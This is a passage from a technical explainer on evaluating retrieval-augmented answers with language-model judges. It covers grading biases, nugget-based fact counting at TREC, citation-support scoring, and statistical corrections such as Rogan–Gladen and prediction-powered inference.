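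Some of this bunching is unavoidable, because when the correct grade is at the end of the scale, any error must be towards the middle. To allow for that, the researchers compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on human grades. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's grades and 25.6% of the trained model's, so GPT-5 bunched its grades moderately more.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26% of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22% of those that deserved a 5. This may simply mean that it couldn't tell the two grades apart. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude, from the 26 drawings that got a 5 but deserved a 4, that it could recognise extreme drawings but tended not to grade them accordingly.

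Adding 30 graded examples to the prompt, five for each grade, cut GPT-5's average error from 0.67 to 0.56 of a grade. Accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. Removing the medical vocabulary made the grades worse. Without examples, the newer GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, with an average error of 0.75.

With text, grades often bunch near the top instead. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this in a test of 12 judges that had no reference answers. When GPT-4o mini rated conference papers for Huang and Zhou, 87 of 232 papers shared its highest score, so the ratings couldn't identify a top 20. Moving the pass mark can't separate papers with the same score, but moving it until the judge failed as many papers as the human reviewers did raised kappa from 0.004 to 0.112 on the full set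 of 11,513 papers. A single human reviewer reached 0.341 against the others.

Some bunching of grades comes from a bias toward particular numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this bias by prompting five small open models to pick a random whole number from the grading scale. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus 2 favoured the highest numbers, Gemma 2 favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen 2.5 and Mistral tended to pick 1. These biases changed when the prompt also described the grading task.

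The correction lowers the probability of the numbers that a model overuses:

corrected probability of a grade ∝ original probability × (1 / (number of grades × probability of that grade in the random test))^λ

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to grade 5 and 0.4 to grade 4, and when picking grades at random, it chose 5 in 40% of cases and 4 in 20%. With λ = 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.43 for grade 5 and 0.57 for grade 4, and the weighted grade falls from 4.6 to 4.43.

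On the task closest to answer similarity, rating sentence pairs from 0 to 5, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human grades from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of that gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained only about 0.02 on average. On a test of helpfulness, the correction barely changed the average correlation. Most of the models gave nearly everything a 3, but they hadn't been biased towards 3 in the random test, so the correction made that grade even more likely. Asato and colleagues tested no large or recent models, and the method needs token probabilities. For most evaluators, it is simpler to add a few perfect and a few plainly wrong answers to each test set and check that they get a 5 and a 0.

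### Rubric order, labels and example grades

Small changes to a rubric's format also change grades. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the grades from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, shuffled them, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows how many grades changed on BiGGen-Bench at temperature 0.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
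|---|---|---|---|
| Grades listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 28.6% | 46.2% |
| Grades in random order | 22.6% | 26.1% | 34.9% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 25.1% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with grade 5 added | 45.5% | 37.6% | 36.5% |

These figures overstate bias because Li and colleagues didn't subtract the grades that would change anyway if the model graded the same answers again. In the scale-reversal study, GPT-4o mini changed about 6% of its grades when it graded this benchmark a second time. If GPT-4o is similar, about a quarter of the 23.6% is random error.

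Changing the layout changed many grades but hardly affected agreement with human graders. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human grades was 0.567 with the normal layout and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the other four. The paper recommends unconventional layouts, such as descending order or letter grades, but the gains are small, and a layout that improves one judge's grading often worsens another's. It is more important to use the same layout for every system in a comparison.

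*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) attributes part of the effect to where each grade appears in the list. Across six judges and four datasets, judges favoured certain positions regardless of which grade was there. The paper proposes grading each answer several times and rotating the list so that every grade appears equally often in every position. In prompts with more than one criterion, the order of the criteria also affected the grades.

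Another drawback of grading several criteria in one call is the halo effect, in which a general impression of the text influences every grade. In Sunkavalli's study, using a separate call for each criterion cut the unexplained correlation between the grades from 0.31 to 0.16. Human raters show the same effect, and in a matched comparison no model judge showed it more strongly than the more affected of two trained people. Separate calls are still worthwhile for anyone who wants to measure faithfulness and relevance independently.

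A grade attached to an example answer had the largest effect in Li and colleagues' tests. When the prompt contained a reference answer with a grade from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give that same grade to the answer being graded. A reference with full marks didn't have this effect, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people. In single runs without a reference, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human grades was 0.567 on BiGGen-Bench and 0.553 on a second benchmark. With a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three runs, it rose to 0.605 and 0.634. So the large share of changed grades in the last row of the table was mostly an improvement for GPT-4o. An evaluator who supplies one example should choose a full-mark answer. If lower grades need examples too, supplying one for every grade is safer than supplying only an answer graded 4.

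### Longer answers

Early language model judges preferred long answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect in old MT-Bench data with GPT-4 as the judge. If two answers were equally good but one was a standard deviation longer, the longer one would win about 54% of the time instead of 50%.

The preference for longer answers may have almost disappeared in judges from 2026. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of MT-Bench answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Correlations this close to zero are slightly suspicious, because fuller answers are often better and a good judge would therefore favor longer ones. The test also used only one prompt and no grades, so it is weak evidence about judges that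 score single answers from 0 to 5.

Neither study tested whether a reference answer reduces the preference. A reference may reverse the preference, since a judge that compares an answer with a short reference can treat correct extra details as faults. A developer can check this by adding a redundant sentence to 50 answers and grading them again. As with the reversed scale, the developer has to compare the change in grades with the change from grading the original answers twice.

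Position bias, the tendency to prefer the answer shown first or second, arises only when a judge compares two answers. In Norman and colleagues' test, the judges' choices differed from an even split between the positions by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. The most biased judge, Qwen3 8B, was also among the most consistent, with a repeat reliability of 0.99, so consistency does not show that a judge is unbiased. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts balances the effect.

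### Answers from related models

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of a related model, much as it favours its own choices when it both ranks passages and labels their relevance. Katoch and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's models enough to raise their chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 60%. This estimate is weak because it has no confidence interval and, if GPT-4 made all the judgments, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's models or they were better. The paper also reports that correcting for judge effects raised the ratings of the models related to the judge, although removing favouritism should have lowered them.

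It is unclear whether 2026 judges still do this. The closest recent evidence is GPT-5.5's ambiguous preference for a passage order made by a GPT-5.6 model. When the answer is a single fact, a reference answer should reduce favouritism, because the judge can check the response against it. A reference written by a related model could increase favouritism, since the two models would probably share phrasing and mistakes.

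The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the answering model. If the comparison includes systems from several companies, human grades on a sample can reveal favouritism. Suppose people give two systems an average of 3.8 each, and the judge gives 4.2 to the system from its own company and 3.9 to the other. The judge grades both systems higher than people do, but the gap is 0.3 points larger for the system from its own company.

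### Fluent but wrong answers

To reject a confident, well-written mistake without a reference, a judge has to know the right answer or work it out. JudgeBench tests this with pairs in which only one response is correct. Norman and colleagues ran it with the models' built-in reasoning turned off and found large differences between generations. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o chose the correct response in 67% of pairs, GPT-4.1 in 75% and GPT-5.4 in 81%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 96%. Guessing would give 50%. The best judges of early 2026 therefore rarely choose the wrong response on such questions, but GPT-5.4, a well-known recent model, still did so in nearly one pair in five.

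Instructions alone don't make a weak judge accurate. In their prompt for JudgeBench, Kim and colleagues told the judge to solve the problem first and warned it that a confident, well-formatted response can be wrong, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy was still only 59%.

A reference answer probably does more to stop a judge from accepting wrong answers than to prevent any other error. Huang and Zhou cite earlier work in which language models that had to verify an answer accepted wrong ones at least 76% of the time. The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff supplied with reference answers, by contrast, were seldom wrong. The questions and models differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the reference answers.

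## Is counting facts more reliable than grading the whole answer?

An evaluator can list the facts that a good answer needs and check whether each one is there, instead of choosing between a 3 and a 4. This makes the score easier to explain and to dispute. Models that count facts rank systems in nearly the same order as people who count them. The few direct comparisons don't establish that counting facts is more accurate than giving an overall grade.

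Evaluators call each of these facts a nugget. The Altman answer, for example, contains one of the two expected nuggets, so it scores 1 out of 2. TREC's assessors first scored answers this way in 2003, entirely by hand. Ragas's factual F1 is also based on counting facts, but those facts come from a single reference answer. Nuggets can come from many relevant passages, so nobody has to write a reference answer first.

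### From passages to a score

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, which has GPT-4o do the work in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** The model reads the passages that are at least related to the question (grade 1 or higher) and keeps updating a list of facts, each 1 to 12 words long. The list can have up to 30 facts, with the most important first.
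2. **Importance.** The model labels each fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. The program puts the vital facts first and keeps the top 20.
3. **Assignment.** For each answer, the model labels every nugget as having full support, partial support or no support. The answer can express a nugget in completely different words.

The main score is strict vital recall:

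strict vital recall = (vital nuggets with full support) / (all vital nuggets)

Partial support earns nothing, and okay nuggets don't count. A system's score is its average over all the questions.

### One answer, fact by fact

One question at TREC 2024 was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. A GPT-4o system answered that they captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them to European traders. It added that they did this for the economic benefits and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's success. The table shows five of the question's nuggets, shortened, with the judge's labels for this answer.

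| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | vital | full |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more people | vital | none |
| Rulers received firearms in exchange | vital | partial |
| Their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale | vital | full |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | okay | partial |

On these five nuggets, strict vital recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The firearms nugget probably got partial support because the answer mentions economic benefits without naming any goods. If the judge had given it full instead of partial support, the score would have been 0.75.

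This answer would probably get a 3 under the STS anchors because important information is missing. A developer couldn't tell from that grade what was missing, but can from the list. The developer can then search the retrieved passages for firearms. If the passages mention them, the model left them out, and if not, the retriever missed them. An overall grade can also hide repetition. The answer's summary repeats its opening sentence almost word for word, which may make the answer seem more thorough but adds nothing to the count.

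### How well automatic counts match human counts

For TREC 2024, Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scores for 45 systems with two kinds of human score. For 36 questions, assessors edited a model's draft list of facts and then checked every answer themselves. Tau between the human and automatic rankings was 0.887. For another 20 questions, assessors wrote the list from scratch, and tau was 0.727, so about one pair of systems in seven was in a different order in the two rankings. Part of this drop comes from having fewer questions, since tau in the first comparison also falls to 0.826 with only 20. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the draft lists may explain some of the rest, because assessors who start from a model's list may end up with a similar one.

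Agreement was much lower on single questions, with an average tau between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the comparison. Pradeep and colleagues call the method inadequate for debugging individual answers. When people edited the list of nuggets and the model only checked the answers, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Leaving the checks to the model also saves a lot of labour, because each question requires about 630 of them (45 answers times about 14 nuggets).

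All these figures compare one fact count with another. They don't show that readers prefer the answers with more nuggets.

TREC 2025 repeated the comparison with longer questions and newer models. The table gives the average strict vital recall of the 20 systems whose answers people checked. The averages and taus are calculated from the rounded scores that Upadhyay and colleagues published for 22 questions.

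| Passage labels | Nugget list | Checking of answers | Average score | Tau with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | model's draft, edited by people | people | 0.25 | – |
| people | model's draft, edited by people | model | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| people | model | model | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| model | model | model | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The rankings are similar in every row, but the scores differ. Using the same nuggets, the judge scored all 20 systems 0.03 to 0.16 higher than people did. The system with the largest increase moved from sixth place to third.

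In 2024, the judge model was stricter than people. Using the same edited lists, people found full support for 36% of nuggets and GPT-4o for 27%, largely because GPT-4o chose "partial support" nearly three times as often. The cause of the reversal is unclear because both the judge model and the style of question changed between the two years. Correcting the 2025 scores for the strictness seen in 2024 would have made them less accurate.

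The scores also depend on who labels the passages, because those labels determine which passages supply the facts. When automatic relevance labels replaced human ones, the score of a system from the University of Tokyo fell from 0.55 to 0.41, moving it from first place to joint seventh, although its answers hadn't changed. Most other systems' scores also fell, so the ranking changed less than the scores did.

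Upadhyay and colleagues also report a more lenient score. Each nugget belongs to one part of the request, such as athletes' pay, and an answer covers a part if it fully supports at least one of that part's nuggets. The system that did best in human checks covered 70% of the parts but only 39% of the vital nuggets, so it addressed most of the request without much detail.

### Do the cited passages support the answer?

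An answer can contain every nugget and still cite the wrong passages. TREC therefore scores citations separately, by checking whether the passage cited after a sentence supports that sentence. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0:

weighted precision = (sum of support values) / (number of citations checked)

weighted recall = (sum of support values) / (number of sentences in the answer)

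In the track's example, an answer has three sentences. One citation partly supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.50.

A sentence at TREC 2024 could have up to 20 citations, but to save money the assessors and the judge checked only the first. Precision is supposed to penalise unnecessary citations, yet a system could follow one good citation with 19 useless ones without lowering its score. If every sentence has at least one citation, precision and recall are identical.

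*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with human assessors' labels for how well a passage supports a sentence. They agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, and kappa, calculated from the published label counts, is about 0.33. The two sets of labels still ranked the systems similarly, with a tau above 0.79. Agreement was higher, at 72%, on other questions where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, which may partly reflect a reluctance to overrule it.

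The published counts imply that in about five out of six disagreements, either GPT-4o or the assessor had chosen the partial support label. In the most common type of disagreement, GPT-4o labeled an item as partial support and the assessor labeled it as no support.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs. Among the pairs that the first assessor had labeled without seeing GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first assessor 31% of the time. Some of the assessors' mistakes came from careless reading. One assessor found no support for an answer's statement that two singers were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. GPT-4o's mistakes included treating police and security specialists as the same thing and overlooking the end of a sentence.

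This result suggests that human labels are a poor gold standard for citation support, but it doesn't show that the judge is right. The second opinion came from one person, who still disagreed with GPT-4o on about half of the pairs. Llama 3.1 405B agreed more closely with GPT-4o, but two models given the same prompt may make the same mistakes.

In 2025, the judge was gpt-oss-120b. For every system that both it and people scored, its weighted recall score was higher than theirs. The differences ranged from about 0.02 to 0.31, and one system moved from 17th place in the human ranking to sixth in the judge's. Citation scores from a judge are therefore likely to be too high, by amounts that vary between systems.

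High citation support doesn't mean an answer is useful. In 2025, the system with the best human score for citations (0.84) had the worst strict vital recall (0.06) of the 20 systems whose nuggets people checked. Its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it mostly copied sentences from the passages, which makes support easy to achieve. The system with the best strict vital recall had a citation score of only 0.36.

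*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related track on writing reports from multilingual news, in which a nugget counts as covered only if the citations also support the sentence that mentions it. This prevents a system from getting credit for facts it can't source, but a wrong support label can make the system lose credit for a nugget it did cover.

### Checking claims instead of sentences

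A partial support label is imprecise when a sentence makes several claims. The sentence gets 0.5 whether the passage supports nine of its ten claims or only one. Checking each claim separately, as Ragas's faithfulness score does, gives 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, argue that sentence-level checking also rewards unnatural writing, because a system can raise its score by putting each claim in its own short sentence. They tested their claim-level method on reports from the RAGTIME track. For citation support, its ranking of systems correlated with the ranking from human labels at a tau of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for Auto-ARGUE, an established sentence-level tool. For coverage of the expected information, the figures were 0.78 and 0.55. The two tools differ in other ways, so checking claims instead of sentences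 may not explain the whole gap.

Checking each claim separately takes more calls to the judge, and the model that splits sentences into claims can make mistakes. For example, it has to replace "he" in "he resigned in May" with a name before the claim can be checked, and it may pick the wrong name.

### Who chooses the facts?

A list of nuggets shows the standard used to grade an answer, but someone still has to choose that standard. Pradeep and colleagues also print five nuggets from the list that assessors edited for the question about African rulers. Only one of the five is labeled vital, that the rulers sold slaves to European traders, and the answer contains it. The sale of war captives is labeled okay. On the nuggets shown, the same answer scores 0.50 by the model's list and 1.00 by the assessors' list. Both samples are small, but across the 36 questions with edited lists, the assessors'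 lists also had fewer vital nuggets, about nine per question compared with about twelve in the fully automatic lists.

Assessors spent about an hour per question editing a draft list of facts and about two and a half hours writing one from scratch, so a test set of 100 questions would take about 100 or 250 hours before anyone checked an answer. The lists can be reused, though, so a company that tests its system every week would spread that work over many runs.

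Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects to editing a model's draft, because people under time pressure tend to approve what they see. In her prototype, an expert first highlights or notes what matters in some sample answers. A model then turns the notes into consistently worded nuggets and looks for them in every answer. This division of labour is sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether it produces better lists. TREC's assessors also spent an hour on each draft, which suggests that they did more than approve it.

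Fully automatic lists can also count the same fact twice. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Statue of Liberty's height, which might appear as 305 feet in one document and 93 metres in another. Their program writes each nugget as a question with a set of accepted answers, so both heights belong to one nugget. System rankings based on these lists had a tau of 0.73 with rankings based on human-written lists, but only 0.51 with rankings for which people had also checked the answers.

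Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Insider Knowledge* that a fact count also becomes meaningless when the system being tested can predict which facts are on the list.

### What a count leaves out

Strict vital recall measures only whether facts are present. If the answer about African rulers had also given a false date for the end of the trade, its score would still be 0.50. Dietz's tool addresses this with a third category, facts to avoid, which lower the score when they appear. But an evaluator can list only errors that somebody has anticipated, so an unexpected false claim goes unpenalized unless a separate check of the citations catches it.

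The order of the facts doesn't affect the score either. A clear explanation and a jumble of disconnected statements score the same if they contain the same nuggets. TREC's 400-word limit keeps systems from listing everything they retrieved, but a company that counts nuggets without such a limit would reward length. The score also doesn't reflect emphasis. Every vital nugget has equal weight, and an answer can mention the most important fact in passing at the end and still get full credit for it. A person giving an overall grade can take all of this into account, but it is hard to tell afterwards whether they did.

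### Fact counts against overall grades

Martin and colleagues compared the two approaches, using human annotators for both. Three versions of a system wrote articles from videos on ten topics. The annotators gave each article an overall grade from 1 to 5 for qualities such as factuality, coherence and fluency. They also checked each article claim by claim, first against a human-written reference and then against the videos.

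The overall grades had an average tau of 0.66 with scores from comparing the claims with the reference, but only 0.12 with scores from comparing them with the videos. So the grades reflected how much of the expected content an article contained, but hardly reflected whether the sources supported it. This is a strong reason to check support separately in a retrieval-augmented system, whose main purpose is to base answers on its sources. However, the study covered only 30 articles, and it had no third measure that could show which method is more accurate.

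On a second set of video-based articles, an automatic count of the reference claims in each article had an average tau of −0.20 with people's overall grades. The count compares one text with another, so this result can't be due to models' difficulty in checking claims against video, the main reason Martin and colleagues give for weak results with video. The references may have been incomplete, or the graders may have cared more about something else, such as readability.

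Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether yes-or-no checklists help a judge agree with people. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six different ways, and eight models used them to judge answers to general instructions. The researchers also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts on an answer disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist when the judge chose the better of two responses, but in none of the 48 when it graded single responses from 1 to 5.

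That result suggests that a checklist may not fix a 0-to-5 grade, but it doesn't refute fact counting. The judges still gave an overall grade after completing the checklist, and that grade didn't have to match their findings. The test had only 250 graded responses, and the three experts who graded them agreed only moderately. Seven of the eight judges were also small models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

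Neither study compares a fact count with a 0-to-5 grade on the same retrieval-augmented answers. Until one does, the better choice depends mostly on the question. Counting facts works well when a good answer consists of several definite facts, such as the conditions for a refund, but badly when the user wants advice or a summary in a particular style, because much of what makes such an answer good is hard to write down as facts. A developer who needs both measures can count the facts and have the judge grade only clarity and organisation in a separate call.

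## How should the scores be averaged, compared and corrected?

Plain means are usually enough to compare two systems that answered the same questions and were graded by the same judge, provided the evaluator reports each metric separately and looks at the distribution of grades. They are less reliable as measures of how good each system is, because averaging doesn't remove a judge's systematic errors. To correct those errors, the evaluator needs human grades for a sample of the answers, often one or two hundred.

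### One number for five metrics

Tonic Validate's overall score is the mean of whichever metrics the developer ran. According to the *RAG metrics reference*, answer similarity is first divided by 5 so that every metric lies between 0 and 1. For the Sam Altman example, the overall score is

(1.0 + 4.0/5 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.76

With the similarity grade of 3.0 from LlamaIndex's repeat run, it is 0.72.

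The overall score does not show which part of the system is at fault. In the variant where the retriever returns a passage about Altman's birthplace instead of one about his force of will, retrieval precision falls to 0.5 and augmentation precision rises to 1.0. The other three scores stay the same, so the overall score is still 0.76, even though the developer now needs to fix the search rather than the prompt.

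The score also depends on which metrics the developer includes:

| Metrics included for the Altman answer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.76 |
| All except answer similarity | 0.75 |
| All except augmentation accuracy | 0.83 |
| Retrieval precision, answer similarity, answer consistency | 0.93 |
| Answer similarity and the two augmentation scores | 0.60 |

On some of Tonic Validate's other metrics, a higher score is worse. The hate speech metric is 1 if the answer contains hate speech and 0 if it doesn't, and the documented formula rescales only answer similarity. If the software follows that formula literally, adding this metric would lower the harmless Altman answer's average to 0.63, while a hateful answer with the same five other scores would get 0.80.

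Tonic.ai uses a plain mean because it is simple and developers can choose their own metrics. Its documentation sensibly recommends working on the weakest metrics and treats the overall score as an optional summary. If the set of metrics stays fixed, developers can at least use the score to notice that something has changed.

An average of several metrics is a poor basis for choosing between systems, as Bal and Puhan's biomedical comparison shows. Their re-ranking strategy had the highest average of precision, recall, faithfulness and answer relevance, at 0.827, just ahead of ordinary vector search at 0.822. Re-ranking had better precision (0.852 against 0.809), but vector search had better recall (0.887 against 0.852), so counting recall twice would reverse the order, to 0.832 and 0.835. A system with no retrieval had the best faithfulness score, 0.978, because DeepEval checks for contradictions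 with the retrieved passages and there were no passages to contradict. Evaluators could avoid rewarding such a system for its faithfulness score by setting a minimum for each metric in advance.

### What a mean grade assumes

Averaging grades treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose system A's answers get grades of 5, 1 and 1, and system B's get 2, 2 and 2. A has the higher mean, 2.33 to 2.00. But if a 5 is worth only 3.5, A's mean falls to 1.83 and B's is higher. Katoch and colleagues, citing Liddell and Kruschke, warn that treating ordinal grades as evenly spaced can systematically reverse results, and that collecting more data doesn't help.

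An evaluator can check whether the spacing matters by comparing the share of answers at or above each grade.

| Share of answers graded at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| System B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mean grade is the sum of a row, which gives each step between grades the same weight. If one system's share is at least as high as the other's in every column, its average can't be lower, whatever weights the steps are given. Here A leads in three columns and B leads in one, so which system has the higher average depends on the weights.

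The simplest alternative to the mean is to publish the whole distribution, which takes six numbers on a 0-to-5 scale. The distribution can show problems that a mean hides, such as the many zeros in LlamaIndex's faulty run.

Another option is to report the share of answers that reach a threshold. This requires no assumption about the spacing between grades, but the choice of threshold can decide which system wins. A beats B by 33% to 0% with a threshold of 4, but loses by 33% to 100% with a threshold of 2. The threshold should have a practical meaning, such as the lowest grade at which a company would send an answer to a customer, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

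### Separating the system, the question and the judge

The third alternative is a statistical model made for ordered grades. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, explains each grade by the quality of the system, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the judge. In Katoch and colleagues' version, the odds of getting grade k instead of the grade below it are

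log(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Each grade has its own threshold, so the steps between grades can differ in size. Suppose a system has a quality of 1.0, the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold for grade 4 is 0.2. If the judge's severity is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0, so grades 3 and 4 are equally likely. If the judge is lenient, with a severity of −0.7, the right-hand side is 1.0, so a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3. A program estimates all these values together from the grades.

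The estimates also test the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that in the Rasch tradition the data have to fit the model, and the order of the thresholds indicates whether the grades work as intended. If the threshold for 4 is lower than the threshold for 3, 3 is never the most likely grade, and its anchor probably needs rewriting. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits the model to summaries graded from 1 to 5, also checks how far the predicted grades are from the actual ones and whether the raters used all five grades.

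The model is most useful when systems had different judges or different questions, for instance because a company replaced its judge halfway through the year. It can then keep a system from winning merely because its judge was lenient. But it needs some overlap, such as a set of answers that both judges graded, to separate the strictness of a judge from the quality of a system.

When every system answers the same questions and has the same judge, the Rasch model ranks the systems in the same order as the plain mean, because its estimate of a system's quality depends only on the total of the system's grades. Grades of 5, 1 and 1 still rank above 2, 2 and 2. The model changes the distances between systems but doesn't solve the spacing problem in the ranking. Other ordinal models, such as ordered probit regression, can give a different order.

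Katoch and colleagues' results fit this. In simulations with 30 language models, their method, which combines grades with pairwise comparisons, had the largest advantage over simple averages when the models had been compared with different opponents. On real MT-Bench data, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, which means that one in ten pairs of models was in a different order. Without human judgments for comparison, it is unclear which ranking was better.

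A plain mean is therefore defensible for an ordinary test with one judge and one set of questions. Readers can understand and recalculate it, and the best-developed methods for correcting a judge's errors were designed for means. Also publishing the distribution of grades lets readers see whether the result depends on the spacing between grades.

### Correcting a pass rate

For pass-or-fail verdicts, an evaluator needs to know two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses both:

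corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 70% of the answers, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%. As a check, if 62% of the answers are correct, the judge passes 95% of those and 30% of the others, which adds up to about 70% of all the answers.

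The same judge can also make a good system look worse than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true pass rate at which the bias changes direction, which is 86% for this judge. The judge passes too many answers below that rate and too few above it.

People have to label a sample to measure the judge's two error rates. Suppose they label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 123 correct and 77 wrong. The judge passed 117 of the correct answers and 23 of the wrong ones. It also grades 1,000 other answers and passes 700. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 70% for the corrected rate. The interval for the uncorrected 70% is much narrower, 67% to 73%, but doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

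The human labels alone would have given 62% with an interval of 55% to 68%, so adding the judge's verdicts widened the interval. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough for the correction to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The paper's formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the correction to help, even in the most favourable case, with unlimited judge verdicts and a true pass rate of 50%.

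Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge in that example passes 30% of the answers and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected pass rate is exactly zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. For the judge described earlier, an interval of 10 points would take about 400 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from that judge.

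### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction works for grades as well as verdicts, and uses the human sample more efficiently. Suppose the judge's mean grade is 4.1 over 1,000 answers. People grade another 100 answers from the same system, and their average is 0.3 lower than the judge's average on those 100. The corrected mean is 4.1 − 0.3 = 3.8. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023:

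corrected mean = judge's mean on the other answers + mean of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

The margin of error depends on how much the difference between human and judge grades varies from answer to answer. If the standard deviation is 1.0 for the judge's grades and 0.8 for the differences, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(1.0²/1,000 + 0.8²/100), or 0.17. The 95% interval for the corrected mean is then about 3.6 to 4.0. If the human grades have a standard deviation of 1.1, the 100 human grades alone would have a margin of 0.22. The correction removes a constant error, such as grades that are always 0.3 too high, but if the judge's grades are often two points too high or too low, the result is less precise than the human grades alone.

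A tuned version, called PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected mean = human mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean on the other answers − judge's mean on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge. The program chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. The table compares the methods on the earlier pass-rate example, using the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and from Lee and colleagues.

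| Method | Pass rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 answers | 70% | 2.8 |
| Human labels alone, 200 answers | 62% | 6.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 62% | 8.3 |
| PPI | 62% | 5.9 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.61) | 62% | 5.2 |

PPI++ makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 330 would be without it. More verdicts from the judge would add little, since even an unlimited number would make the labels only as informative as about 380. That limit is the number of human labels divided by (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, here 0.69.

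Correcting a weak judge's scores gains almost nothing over using the human sample alone. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 414 to 494 human choices between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. They used 10% of the choices as the human sample and GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 choices in the human sample would alone give an interval about 0.25 wide. So PPI++ was by far the best correction, but using these judges apparently saved no human labour.

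PPI and PPI++ require the human-labelled answers to be a random sample of the system's answers. An evaluator might instead prefer to label equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, to learn more about the judge's mistakes. PPI would then give 57.5% instead of 61.5% for the judge in the example. Rogan–Gladen would still give the right result, because it only requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for it.

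### From ARES to the methods of 2026

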